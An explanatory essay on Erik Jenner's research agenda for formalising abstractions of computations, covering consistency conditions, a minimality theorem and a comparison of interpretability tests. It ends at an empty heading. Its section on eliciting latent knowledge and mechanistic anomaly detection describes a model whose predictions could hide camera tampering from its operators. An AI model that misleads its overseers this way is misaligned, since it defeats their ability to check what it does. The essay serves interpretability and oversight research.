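# Erik Jenner's research agenda on abstractions of computations

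## What the agenda asked, and why

Erik Jenner published "Formalizing abstractions of computations", a research agenda in AI safety, on 2 February 2023. He was a PhD student at the time and later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The agenda is about how a complicated computation, such as a neural network, relates to simpler descriptions of it. Some of these descriptions cover only the computation's output, while others also describe the process that produces it. Jenner wanted a precise criterion for identifying the second kind, which he called abstractions. An abstraction discards some information about the process and keeps the rest.

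Programmers often use abstractions. Pseudocode can specify exactly what a program returns without specifying which sorting algorithm runs at the line "sort this list". Someone who wants to understand the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, starts by finding out what the modules are and how they interact, rather than reading the source code from top to bottom. One of the neural network examples in Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) is a subcircuit, a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers had found a subcircuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, a task called indirect object identification. A description of that circuit leaves out the rest of the network, so it doesn't cover the network's behaviour on most inputs. But it can be used to make predictions about the inputs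 it does cover, unlike descriptions of many other subcircuits.

An abstraction can drop details of a computation's behaviour, for example by keeping only the five most significant digits of the output, or details of its implementation. Dropping behavioural detail always means dropping some implementation detail too, because anyone who has the exact implementation can run it and recover the behaviour. But an abstraction can drop implementation detail without losing any behavioural detail, as pseudocode does.

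Neural networks need to be abstracted because of their size. Their weights are also in a format that people find hard to reason about, but an easier format would not be enough. Jenner points out that a neural network is equivalent to a decision tree, yet nobody could understand how a large network works by looking at its tree.

### Three problems that need a definition of "mechanism"

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires these explanations to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, among other things. A claim like "this subcircuit identifies the indirect object" is falsifiable only if it could fail some test. Checking that outputs match is a weak test, because a quite different mechanism could produce the same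 outputs. Researchers have not settled on such criteria. In *Position*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too loose to yield concrete rules of modelling or inference.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even when its predicted observations would mislead people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on AI alignment theory. Suppose a model predicts very accurately what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. An operator uses the model to choose a plan for guarding the diamond and picks one whose predicted footage shows the diamond in place. The footage could look the same if a thief took the diamond and tampered with the cameras. The model may well represent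 the tampering in its internal state, but the operator sees only the footage. Training the model to answer questions about the diamond doesn't obviously help, because people can label only the cases they can judge, and in those cases the truthful answer is the same as the answer a person would give after watching the footage.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a possible approach. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault, and find the normal reason, inside the model, for predicting that appearance. They would then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. The reason might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put. A robber who swaps in a fake between two frames of video breaks that explanation, even if the fake is perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally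 stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but in the swap a huge disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags an output when the model produces it by a different internal mechanism than on trusted inputs. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. MAD looks at how the model processes an input, so a bizarre input can count as normal and an innocuous one as anomalous.

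The proposal depends on a notion of "reason" that nobody had. ARC acknowledged this and was trying to construct one from heuristic arguments, which are estimates that fall short of proof and that further considerations can revise. In April 2024, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels still knew of no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and thought that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem (*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*). In 2023, Jenner had suggested that abstractions might provide one. Roughly, a network would be using the same mechanism on two inputs if the same abstraction accounted for both outputs. He said he had not thought this through yet.

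### What the framework was to deliver

Jenner wanted a formal framework that would determine all the possible abstractions of a given computation and identify which are most useful for a given purpose, such as detecting deception. The next step would be an algorithm that searches a network for good abstractions. In the best case described in *Research agenda*, this algorithm would be general and efficient. Jenner thought it more plausible that the search would be very hard in some situations, and that researchers would make do with a formal specification plus special-purpose methods for the cases that matter. If even that failed, thinking about the problem might suggest interpretability techniques that no one was considering.

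He also had Tracr in mind for testing the search. Tracr is a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A researcher could write a program, compile it, and check whether the search recovers the program's structure from the weights.

Jenner's agenda studies computations in general, even though the worry is about neural networks, partly because a general definition can be tested against more known examples, which makes a wrong one easier to catch. An AI system may also include more than a single network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, combines a network with a separate tree search, which a theory of single feedforward networks would not cover. Jenner still gave extra weight to fixed computational graphs and was ready to specialise if the general case proved too messy.

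Jenner's answer to whether the agenda was just mechanistic interpretability began "Yeah, kind of", but he saw some differences. His approach was more theoretical and was meant to complement experiments, which he thought were more likely to improve circuit analysis. It aimed to automate interpretability from the top down, while some other efforts automated progressively larger parts of manual techniques. It also put less weight on human understanding, since software verification already relies on abstractions that nobody needs to read, and an anomaly detector only has to give a verdict.

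The last difference was that Jenner wanted to survey what kinds of abstraction exist before studying one in depth. His *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (2022) gives the clearest explanation of why. It compares two kinds of explanation to a chapter of a book, which gives part of the text exactly and leaves out the rest, and a summary, which covers the whole book loosely. A full explanation of one subcircuit is like a chapter. A summary of a chess-playing network might be that it runs a tree search over moves, with one module proposing moves and another judging positions. This roughly describes the network's algorithm, which is different from fitting a simpler function to its outputs. Jenner had the impression that most interpretability research at the time explained individual parts in detail. He thought the two approaches would work better together, since researchers could use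 a map of the modules to choose which ones to study closely.

One of Jenner's stated key uncertainties was whether any useful kinds of abstraction existed beyond subcircuits and modules. If there are none, a general theory could still sharpen the definitions, but the broad survey would give interpretability researchers little they didn't already have.

### Why copy the inside at all?

People ultimately want good behaviour from a network, which raises the question of why a description of it should mirror its internals. Jenner considered a simple Python program that is guaranteed to closely approximate the network's outputs but uses an entirely different algorithm, even at a high level. He conceded that such a program would still be massively useful. The agenda therefore treats structural resemblance only as a means, on the hypothesis that approximating a complicated computation's internal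 structure is the most tractable way to approximate its behaviour robustly.

The word "robustly" matters because the hypothesis has little force on a narrow distribution of inputs, where one can train a smaller model from scratch to give the right outputs. But nothing guarantees that the smaller model generalises as the larger one does. In the vault example, a small model fitted to footage from cameras that had not been tampered with might match the large model's predictions on all such footage without representing tampering at all. The two models' predictions could then differ on the day of the theft, and their earlier agreement would not have revealed this risk. A description of the large model's internals might include the part that represents the cameras, though only if the abstraction keeps that part.

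The Python example also takes the program's guarantee as given. In practice someone has to establish it, and testing covers only the inputs tested. Jenner conjectured that whenever there is a short proof that two circuits compute the same function, it works essentially by showing that they are structurally similar at some level of abstraction. If that were true, easily proved guarantees about behaviour would tend to rely on structural similarity, which is close to what the hypothesis requires. But he called the conjecture very informal and would not have been surprised if every reasonable formal version were false. He guessed that it often holds for the circuits and programs people encounter in practice.

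Jenner claimed only that the hypothesis seemed intuitively plausible and held in some examples. This is weak support for a comparative claim, because cases where studying the structure helped can't show that no other approach would have been easier.

A commenter on the agenda also pointed out that abstractions of real systems almost always leak, meaning that the details they discard end up making their predictions wrong. The commenter estimated that a safety result that holds only for perfect abstractions would have about a 20% chance of being useful. Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction of a neural network would leak, and could imagine errors accumulating until they became the main problem. He still thought it reasonable to start with the exact case, as long as the insights carried over to leaky abstractions. The hypothesis depends on their carrying over, since an approximation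 of structure is robust only if its small errors stay small.

### Where the idea came from

The agenda grew out of four posts that Jenner wrote between October 2022 and January 2023. The starting point was ontology identification, the problem of translating an AI's picture of the world into one that people correctly understand; ARC had described a mapping of this kind as the core difficulty of ELK. In *How are you dealing with ontology identification?* (2022) Jenner argued that a wide range of alignment proposals run into it. Suppose researchers manage to learn human values as a function $U_{\text{human}}$, which assigns a number to each state of the world as humans conceive of it. The AI plans over states as it represents them, so $U_{\text{human}}$ doesn't apply to them directly. A translation $\tau$ from the AI's states to human ones closes the gap:

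$$U_{\text{AI}} = U_{\text{human}} \circ \tau$$

Training an AI on people's ratings of videos implicitly defines a $\tau$ that nobody chose, which maps each video to what a human viewer would believe is happening. This $\tau$ is bad because the AI learns to produce outcomes that look good on camera.

*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* (2022) followed five days later and contained the idea that later became the centre of the agenda. For example, a robot that has to catch a ball must decide which variables to track. Tracking the colour of the sky doesn't reveal whether the robot has caught the ball. Tracking only whether it has caught the ball isn't enough to predict much about the next moment. The ball's position and velocity in three dimensions meet both requirements, if one ignores the air. In general, the robot should be able to compute the next state of its model from the current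 state alone, and the result should match what it would get by observing the world at the next moment. Jenner hoped that a diagram of such maps might also single out the right translation for ELK. The diagrams he tried led back to existing proposals or to the bad translation above, and he suspected that some important structure was missing.

After the December post on subsets and quotients, Jenner recast the diagrams in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* (2023) uses (co)algebras, which are a general way to describe a set together with an operation on it. With them, the same requirement could apply to addition, random transitions and image classification as well as the passage of time. By then he had learned that his idea was "very, very far from new". Computer scientists had long used similar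 diagrams, under the name of bisimulation, to decide when two systems count as the same process.

*Research agenda* followed in February and was about abstractions of computations rather than of the physical world. Jenner had been working on it for about two months, and on related topics for another two. The agenda contains no theorems or experiments, as he warned readers at the start.

The obvious comparison was with the work of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies natural abstractions, the summaries of the world that many different minds might be expected to share. Wentworth uses probability and mutual information to define an abstraction as the information that still matters far away, after noise has wiped out the local detail. A fully known deterministic program has no such noise. Wentworth also requires an abstraction to hold enough information to predict distant parts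 of the world itself, whereas Jenner required only that it predict its own next state. More abstractions meet this weaker requirement, including an empty one that tracks nothing and so never makes a mistake. Jenner therefore had to add a purpose, some piece of information that the abstraction must contain.

### The criticisms Jenner expected

Jenner worried that the approach was too general. There might be little useful to say about the abstractions of large classes of computations, or the concept might be a mess with no neat theory underneath. He also thought one of the agenda's biggest potential weaknesses was that the problem looks like a hard philosophical one, on which people rarely make progress. He replied that information theory and the theory of causality began from similarly vague ideas, and that nobody knew how hard his exact questions were, because a quick literature search had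 turned up surprisingly little work on them. He had found in January that there was plenty of literature on the diagrams themselves, but there seemed to be no body of work on which abstractions are good, which was also the vaguest part of his own proposal.

The other worry was that even a successful framework wouldn't help. It might only lead to what interpretability researchers were already doing, or finding good abstractions might be infeasible in the cases that matter. Only experiments could settle this, but Jenner had no concrete plans for any and expected to need more theory before there was anything to implement.

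## The formal framework and its minimality theorem

Jenner defines a computation as a tuple $(M, f, \tau, i, o)$. The set $M$ contains the possible memory states, and the step function $f: M \to M$ takes each state to the next one. The stopping rule $\tau$ labels each state True (finished) or False. The input map $i$ turns an input into a starting state, and the output map $o$ reads an output off a state. A run on input $x$ starts at $i(x)$, applies $f$ until $\tau$ gives True, and then applies $o$. Jenner assumes every run eventually stops.

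The memory state has to include everything that affects the rest of the run. For a Turing machine, that means the contents of the tape and the machine's internal state. For a finite automaton, which reads a string one letter at a time, it means the current state and the letters it hasn't read yet.

An abstraction is a map $A: M \to M'$ from memory states to abstract states. It usually sends several memory states to the same abstract state, so one can also think of it as a way of sorting the memory states into groups. An arbitrary grouping may have nothing to do with how the computation works, because $f$ plays no part in it. The consistency condition supplies the connection:

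$$A \circ f = f' \circ A$$

Here $f': M' \to M'$ is a step function on the abstract states. The equation requires that stepping and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then stepping. A suitable $f'$ exists exactly when, for any two states in the same group, their next states also share a group.

For example, suppose the states are 0 to 11 and the step is $f(m) = m + 3 \bmod 12$. The remainder of $m$ on division by 4 is a consistent abstraction. The states 1, 5 and 9 all have remainder 1, and they step to 4, 8 and 0, which all have remainder 0. In general, $f'(r) = r + 3 \bmod 4$, and this still holds when the states wrap around from 11 to 0 because 12 is divisible by 4.

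The abstraction "is $m$ at least 6?" is not consistent. States 1 and 4 are both low (below 6), but 1 steps to 4, which is low, and 4 steps to 7, which is high. Someone who knows only that the current state is low can't work out whether the next state will be low.

### Circuits

The computations Jenner cared about most were circuits, which are networks of nodes, without loops, in which each node computes a value from the nodes that feed into it. A circuit fits the definition once we choose an order for evaluating its nodes. The memory state lists a value for every node, with "undefined" for nodes not yet evaluated, and each step fills in one more value.

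A subcircuit abstraction keeps the values of some nodes and discards the others. If a kept node takes input from a discarded one, $f'$ lacks a value it needs. We can set the missing value to zero or use the value the discarded node has when the circuit runs on another, randomly drawn input. Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they remove part of a network to see what that part does. Jenner thought random replacement was probably better, though it requires a distribution of inputs.

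A modular abstraction divides the nodes into modules and treats each module as one node. The modules must not feed into each other in a loop. A module's abstract value is "undefined" until all its nodes have values. This creates a problem for $f'$ because the abstract state doesn't show how many steps remain before the module is finished. Jenner solved this by adding a counter to the abstract state that records the current position in the evaluation order, though he found this a bit inelegant.

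### The least informative abstraction that answers a question

Two useless abstractions always satisfy the consistency condition. One is the full computation itself, with $M' = M$ and $f' = f$. The other is the empty abstraction, which sends every memory state to a single abstract state. Jenner excludes the empty abstraction by requiring that an abstraction contain some chosen information about the output. *Research agenda* excludes the full computation by also requiring that the abstraction be minimal under some measure of size or complexity. Jenner hoped that the right version of these two requirements would be enough to give "white box" abstractions, which reflect the computation's inner structure.

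One way to make "minimal" precise is to compare abstractions by their information. $A$ contains at least as much information as $B$ if one can compute $B(m)$ from $A(m)$, or equivalently if every group of $A$ lies inside a group of $B$. Some pairs cannot be ranked this way. On the clock, the remainder on division by 3 is also consistent, since adding 3 never changes it, but neither this remainder nor the remainder on division by 4 determines the other. So it was not obvious that a question would always have a single minimal abstraction. Jenner left this open in February 2023 and showed the following month that a unique minimal consistent abstraction always exists.

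The proof starts from a grouping $\sim_0$ that represents the information we want to retain. The groupings of $M$ form a complete lattice. This means that for any collection of groupings there is a unique least informative grouping that contains all of their information, and a unique most informative grouping that contains only what they have in common. Jenner then defines a completion operator, which adds information about the next step to a grouping $\sim$. Two states stay together after completion if and only if

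$$m_1 \sim m_2 \quad \text{and} \quad f(m_1) \sim f(m_2).$$

A grouping is consistent exactly when completion leaves it unchanged, because then the current group already determines the next one. The operator is also monotone, meaning that a more informative grouping never has a less informative completion. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone operator on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. Jenner applies this theorem to the groupings that contain at least the information in $\sim_0$. These also form a complete lattice, and completing one of them gives another, because completion only adds information. The least fixed point in this lattice is the minimal abstraction.

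If there are finitely many states, applying completion until nothing changes gives this fixed point. On the clock, suppose the information to retain is whether $m$ is divisible by 4.

| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| Start | {0, 4, 8}, {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11} |
| 1 | {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11} |
| 2 | {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10}, {3, 7, 11} |

Round 1 separates 1, 5 and 9 from the rest because they step to multiples of 4. Round 2 separates 2, 6 and 10 because they step to 5, 9 and 1. A third round changes nothing, and each of the four groups contains the numbers with the same remainder on division by 4. The same procedure makes the grouping from "is $m$ at least 6?" consistent after one round, with groups {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} and {9, 10, 11}.

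### The same idea in computer science

Computer scientists have long used this procedure to shrink finite automata. *Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) surveys the methods. An automaton accepts a string if it ends in one of its accepting states, and two states are equivalent if exactly the same strings lead from them to acceptance. Merging equivalent states gives the unique smallest automaton that accepts the same strings. Moore's algorithm finds the equivalent states by starting with two groups, accepting and non-accepting, and splitting a group whenever some letter takes two of its members to different groups. If the alphabet has only one letter, there is only one step function, and a round of Moore's algorithm is the same as Jenner's completion operator.

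*A Linear Time Solution to the Single Function Coarsest Partition Problem* (Paige et al., 1985) treats exactly this one-letter case. Its algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states, an improvement on a method from 1974. The search is still hard for a neural network because the number of states is so large. A memory of only 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ states.

Bisimulation, which applies to systems where a state may have several possible successors, also fits the framework. Ranzato and Tapparo's *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation* starts from the known fact that a grouping is a bisimulation exactly when it is stable, meaning that either all the states in a group can step into a given group or none can. When each state has only one successor, stability is the same as the consistency condition.

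Their own framework is abstract interpretation, a way to analyse a program by running it on coarse descriptions of its values, such as "not negative". An analysis is complete if it loses no precision, meaning that $\alpha \circ f = f^\sharp \circ \alpha$. This is Jenner's condition in different notation, except that $\alpha$ applies to sets of values. Squaring a number is complete for signs, because the sign of a number determines the sign of its square. Addition is not complete, because the signs of $-1$ and $1$ are not enough to determine that their sum is zero.

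Abstract interpretation also has a counterpart to Jenner's theorem. Ranzato and Tapparo note that if the functions are continuous, every set of descriptions has a unique minimal complete refinement, called its complete shell. Their paper *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* characterises the standard algorithms for computing bisimulation in terms of these shells. Jenner had only glanced at abstract interpretation when he wrote the agenda, but thought it looked highly relevant.

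He also expected the theorem to hold in the (co)algebra setting of his January post. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* gives an algorithm and a correctness proof at about that level of generality.

### Why Jenner thought the result minor

Jenner had drafted a long post about the theorem before he noticed that the case he cared about was trivial. Suppose we only want to know some aspect $g$ of the final output. Let $A(m)$ be the result of running the computation from state $m$ to the end and applying $g$ to the output. Every state in a run leads to the same output, so $A(m)$ stays constant throughout the run and the abstract step $f'$ is the identity. This abstraction is minimal because $A(m)$ is exactly $g$ of the output, so any other abstraction that determines $g$ of the output also determines $A(m)$.

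For example, a program adds the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4 one at a time, and we want to know whether the sum is odd or even. Its memory state consists of the running total and the numbers not yet added. The running total takes the values 0, 3, 8, 10 and 14, and the minimal abstraction is "even" in all five states. The abstraction would also be "even" in every state if the program added the numbers in reverse order or looked up the answer in a table.

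A more informative abstraction would record whether the running total and each remaining number are odd or even. It starts as "even, with odd, odd, even, even to come", and the next state is "odd, with odd, even, even to come". This abstraction is consistent and shows the program adding one number after another, but it isn't minimal because it keeps more information than the answer. Jenner had hoped that minimality alone would produce white-box abstractions, but it didn't, at least for this way of comparing them.

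The clock example avoids the trivial case because its question applies to every state, not just the last. Even so, the minimal abstraction can fail to simplify anything. Suppose the clock advances one hour at a time and the question is "is $m$ equal to 0?" Each of the twelve states takes a different number of steps to reach 0, so no two can share a group, and the minimal abstraction is the full computation. Jenner had foreseen this in *Research agenda*, where he wrote that the definition effectively puts infinite weight on consistency. He later suggested treating the conditions as competing objectives instead of hard constraints.

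Jenner concluded that the abstraction map has to be simple, either to describe or to compute. In the trivial case, $A$ performs all the rest of the computation. Four additions take little compute, but for a long computation, a limit on the compute $A$ can use would rule this out. He did not say how to measure simplicity or how to trade it off against the other conditions. He also told a reader that he was now much less convinced that minimal abstractions, in the sense of the theorem, were useful for anything.

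One of the agenda's examples is a circuit that outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. At each point in the run, take the values that later nodes still need, and let the map $A$ be 1 if all of these are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the circuit is a tree of AND gates, $A$ equals the final output, whatever the shape of the tree, and $f'$ is the identity. The abstract states and the abstract step are therefore the same as in the trivial case. But this map doesn't run the rest of the circuit, so it can fail if the circuit works differently.

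It does fail if the circuit computes "$a$ AND $b$" as NOT (NOT $a$ OR NOT $b$). After the first NOT gate, the values still needed are 0 and 1 if both inputs were 1, and 1 and 0 if both inputs were 0. $A$ is 0 either way. After the second NOT gate, the values are 0 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second, so $A$ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The same abstract state has two different successors, which violates the consistency condition. The trivial map would have satisfied the condition for both circuits. So a consistent abstraction can be evidence about the mechanism, but only if its map is too simple to perform the computation itself.

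### Limits of the framework

Jenner acknowledged three limits. One is that the consistency condition is exact, while abstractions of real networks are leaky. An approximate version would need a probability distribution over inputs or memory states, and $f'$ would give probabilities for the next abstract state.

Suppose the clock advances one hour at a time, all twelve states are equally likely, and we track only whether $m$ is at least 6. A low state stays low with probability 5/6, so the abstraction predicts one step fairly well. After six steps, every state that started low is high, but applying the one-step probabilities six times gives a 54% chance that it is low. An exact abstraction can't have this problem, because consistency over one step guarantees consistency over any number of steps.

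The commenter who doubted the value of results about perfect abstractions also objected to starting with them. The commenter thought it was a mistake to call the exact case "abstraction" and everything else "approximate abstraction", since leaks and the problems they cause should be central to the theory, and said that a result for the exact case was probably missing 90% of the work. Jenner replied that some hard problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case. He agreed that he should look at leaky abstractions early, and had started to. His reply is reasonable about the search problem, but it does not address how errors accumulate.

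Another limit is that each step of the computation has to match one step of the abstraction. A universal Turing machine $U$ reads a description of another machine $T$ and imitates it. Intuitively, $T$ is a good abstraction of what $U$ does, and in typical constructions one can easily read $T$'s tape and internal state off $U$'s tape. But $U$ takes many steps to imitate a single step of $T$. During most of those steps, $T$'s tape and state don't change, and one can't tell from them when they will next change. Jenner wasn't sure that a trick like the counter for modules would work here.

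A commenter suggested a weaker condition, under which the abstract step only has to match some later state of the full computation. Jenner pointed out that the states in between still need an abstract value, which can't always be recovered from those states. He preferred to let each abstraction include a rule for when it applies. He thought this would be flexible enough for everything, but that in practice it was more important to find out how to search over such rules efficiently, even for circuits.

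The remaining limit is that the framework ignores encoding. It describes a computation only by its states and steps, so readable pseudocode and an unreadable table of numbers can be the same abstraction. The framework therefore addresses the size of neural networks but not their unfamiliar format. Jenner expected moderate extensions to handle leaks and multiple steps. He was less sure about encoding and thought it might be better to treat it as a separate problem.

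### Whether to group states at all

Another reader questioned the choice of groupings, which give every memory state exactly one abstract value. In abstract interpretation, a state can fit many overlapping descriptions, some more precise than others.

An example from Ranzato and Tapparo shows this difference. It has four states, 1 to 4, and the available descriptions are "1 or 2", "3", "4", "any state" and "no state". A richer set of descriptions also includes "3 or 4". Both sets distinguish the same individual states, so both give the grouping {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. But if we know only that the state is 3 or 4, we can express that with the richer set, while in the original set the most precise true description is "any state". Ranzato and Tapparo list five sets of descriptions that give this grouping.

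Jenner suspected that the disagreement was mainly about what counts as one abstraction. A computation has many groupings, from coarse to fine, and each state belongs to a group in every one of them. He still thought groupings were right for his purposes, because he wanted to throw away low-level details, whereas the reader's alternatives seemed to add structure. This defence is fair for following a single run, where the current state is known and its group contains everything the richer descriptions could add. It is weaker for proving something about many inputs at once, which requires describing whole sets of possible states.

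## Three tests of whether an explanation fits a network

Jenner's framework defines when an abstraction is consistent with a computation. Interpretability researchers usually start instead with a guess about how a network works, and need a way to test it. By 2023, two other groups had built such tests. Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford based theirs on the theory of causality, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had developed causal scrubbing. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) described both tests and a version of Jenner's framework in the same notation. They found that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects.

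All three methods treat the network as a computational graph $L$, the low-level model. The explanation is a simpler graph $H$, the high-level model, plus a list that pairs each node of $H$ with a node of $L$. For example, suppose a network takes two pairs of shapes as input and should output "yes" if both pairs contain equal shapes or both contain different shapes. The correct output is "yes" for both "square, square, circle, circle" and "square, circle, star, moon". A natural $H$ has a node for "the first two are equal", a node for "the last two are equal", and an output node that checks whether those two nodes have the same value. The list pairs each of these nodes with the activations in $L$ that are supposed to play its role.

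### The causal abstraction condition

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from its direct causes. If the model is deterministic and has no cycles, the inputs determine every value, and we can compute the values in order. A computational graph works the same way, so the two are equivalent. Intervening on a causal model means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of its causes. In a network, this means overwriting an activation during a run, which interpretability researchers already did and called ablation.

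The condition needs a map $\tau$ from values in $L$ to values in $H$. In the shapes example, $\tau$ might read "equal" or "different" off the activations of a group of neurons. Let $F_{L_i}$ be the function that takes an input to the values of all nodes in $L$ under an intervention $i$, and let $\tau(i)$ be the matching intervention on $H$. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if, for every $i$,

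$$F_{H_{\tau(i)}} = \tau \circ F_{L_i}$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running $H$. $\tau$ must also leave the output node's value unchanged. Otherwise $\tau$ could map every output to the same value, and $H$ would have nothing to explain. Jenner and his co-authors simplified this condition from the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), first submitted in January 2023.

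Testing the condition directly is hard because nobody knows $\tau$ in advance, and specifying it for every node would take a lot of work.

### How the tests work

Geiger's group avoids the problem by using interchange interventions. For example, the base input could be "square, square, circle, circle" and the source input "square, star, circle, circle". In $H$, the intervention sets the first node to "different", its value on the source input. This no longer matches the second node's value, so $H$ outputs no. In $L$, the intervention copies the activations paired with the first node from the source run into the base run, and the rest of the network then runs as usual. If the explanation is right, the network also outputs no.

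Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of random swaps after which the two outputs agree. It compares only outputs, because comparing intermediate values would require $\tau$. An IIA of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that $H$ is a causal abstraction.

Causal scrubbing intervenes only on $L$ and uses $H$ to choose swaps that should make no difference. For example, it might replace the activations for "square, square" with those for "moon, moon", since $H$ treats all equal pairs alike. It also replaces the activations of any node that $H$ leaves out with those from a random input. If the explanation is right, the network's output should stay the same. The published version compares the average output before and after scrubbing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

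Before making the swaps, causal scrubbing unfolds the graph into a tree. Suppose an input node A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed the output D. A can then affect D along the paths A-B-D, A-C-D and A-B-C-D. In the original graph, replacing B and C blocks every path from A to D, so D can depend on at most two different inputs. The tree has three copies of A and two of B, so each path can start from a different input and D can depend on all three. This tests the network on combinations of activations that swaps on the original graph can't produce.

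Locally consistent abstraction (LCA), Jenner's version for computational graphs, does use $\tau$. It learns the maps, and it accepts $H$ if some choice of them satisfies, for every node $X$ of $H$,

$$f_X \circ \tau = \tau \circ f_{\Pi(X)}$$

Here $f_X$ computes $X$ from its parents, and $\Pi(X)$ is the node of $L$ paired with $X$. The equation applies the consistency condition to each node, treating that node's computation as one step. If it holds exactly on all possible values, the local checks chain together from input to output, and $H$ is a causal abstraction. In practice, researchers can test it only approximately and on samples, and then checking each node against its parents is no longer equivalent to checking effects further downstream.

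### Explanations on which they disagree

| What $H$ does | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a circuit that never affects the output | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Copies the input from node to node | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Includes only one of two duplicate circuits | Reject | Reject | Often accept |
| Runs a chaotic simulation at lower precision | Large error | Large error | Small error |

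As an example of an invented circuit, suppose $L$ has an inner node that is always 0 and an output that is always 7. $H$ also always outputs 7, but its inner node records whether the input is even. No swap can change either output, so $H$ passes the two tests that compare only outputs. It fails LCA because no map can turn 0 into "even" on some inputs and "odd" on others. Jenner and colleagues thought a preference for simpler explanations might rule out invented circuits, but didn't know whether it would fully make up for ignoring the intermediate values.

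An $H$ whose nodes only store the values of their parents explains nothing. Causal scrubbing accepts it anyway, because such an $H$ treats every difference between inputs as important and so permits no swaps. The other methods reject it because they require the output of $H$ to equal the network's output, and this $H$ outputs only copied values.

For the duplicate circuits, suppose $L$ computes the same score twice and outputs the average of the two copies, while $H$ includes only the first copy and outputs its score. If the base input scores 2 and the source scores 6, swapping the first copy makes $L$ output 4 and $H$ output 6, so the interchange test fails. Causal scrubbing replaces the second copy with its value on a random input, which changes individual outputs. The average output across inputs stays the same in this example, but researchers usually apply scrubbing to the network's loss,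 a measure of its errors, and the loss would rise. The explanation passes LCA on ordinary runs, because both copies always agree and the output equals the first one.

The last row is about a double pendulum, in whose motion tiny errors grow quickly. $L$ simulates it with 64-bit numbers and $H$ with 32-bit numbers. Under LCA, which adds up the small rounding errors made at each step, the fit is good. The other methods compare the final positions, which are unrelated after a long enough simulation. LCA's result is useful to someone who wants to know how the program works, but it would mislead someone who wants to use $H$ to predict the program's output. It also doesn't show the accumulation of errors that worried Jenner's commenter about leaky abstractions.

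Jenner interpreted these disagreements as differences in aim. The output-based tests are meant to ensure that $H$ contains every mechanism that matters for the output, but they allow invented ones. LCA allows omissions as long as $H$ is enough to explain the output, but rejects invented mechanisms. Full causal abstraction is strict about both omissions and invented mechanisms, and anything that satisfies it also passes LCA and the interchange test. Jenner wasn't convinced that stricter is better, because a strict test makes acceptable explanations larger and harder to find, and nobody knew how much strictness helped an explanation remain valid on unfamiliar inputs.

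### Why one swap at a time is not enough

Early versions of the interchange test swapped only one node of $H$ at a time. An appendix to the comparison shows how a wrong explanation can pass such a test. The network $L$ has five identical nodes, each of which checks whether the input $b$ is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority verdict. $H$ assigns different jobs to the five nodes:

- Nodes 1 and 2 check whether $b$ is at least 5.
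- Nodes 3 and 4 check whether $b$ is at most 10.
- Node 5 checks whether $b$ is between 5 and 10.

$H$ outputs "true" if at least four of its nodes are true. Swapping a single node doesn't change the output of $L$, because four of its five nodes still agree. It doesn't change the output of $H$ either. For $b = 7$ all five nodes are true, and losing one leaves four. For $b = 1$ or $b = 18$ only two are true, and gaining one makes three. The wrong explanation therefore gets a perfect score.

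Swapping two nodes at once exposes it. If we take $b = 1$ as the base and replace nodes 1 and 2 with their values on 7, $H$ outputs "true" because nodes 1 to 4 are now true, while $L$ outputs "false" because only two of the five nodes are true.

Causal scrubbing also rejects this $H$. Suppose the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, each with probability 1/3. Only 7 makes $L$ output "true", so its average output is 1/3. Now scrub with 7 as the base. $H$ says that nodes 1 and 2 only check whether the input is at least 5, so scrubbing may fill each of them with its activation on 7 or on 18. In $L$, the node is true on 7 and false on 18, so it ends up true with probability 1/2. The same holds for nodes 3 and 4, where the choice is between 1 and 7. Node 5 stays true. The majority is true if at least two of the first four nodes are, which happens in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of 16 equally likely cases. With 1 or 18 as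 the base, at most two nodes can become true, so the output stays "false". The average after scrubbing is therefore

$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{11}{16} = \frac{11}{48} \approx 0.23$$

instead of 1/3.

### Running costs and a reply

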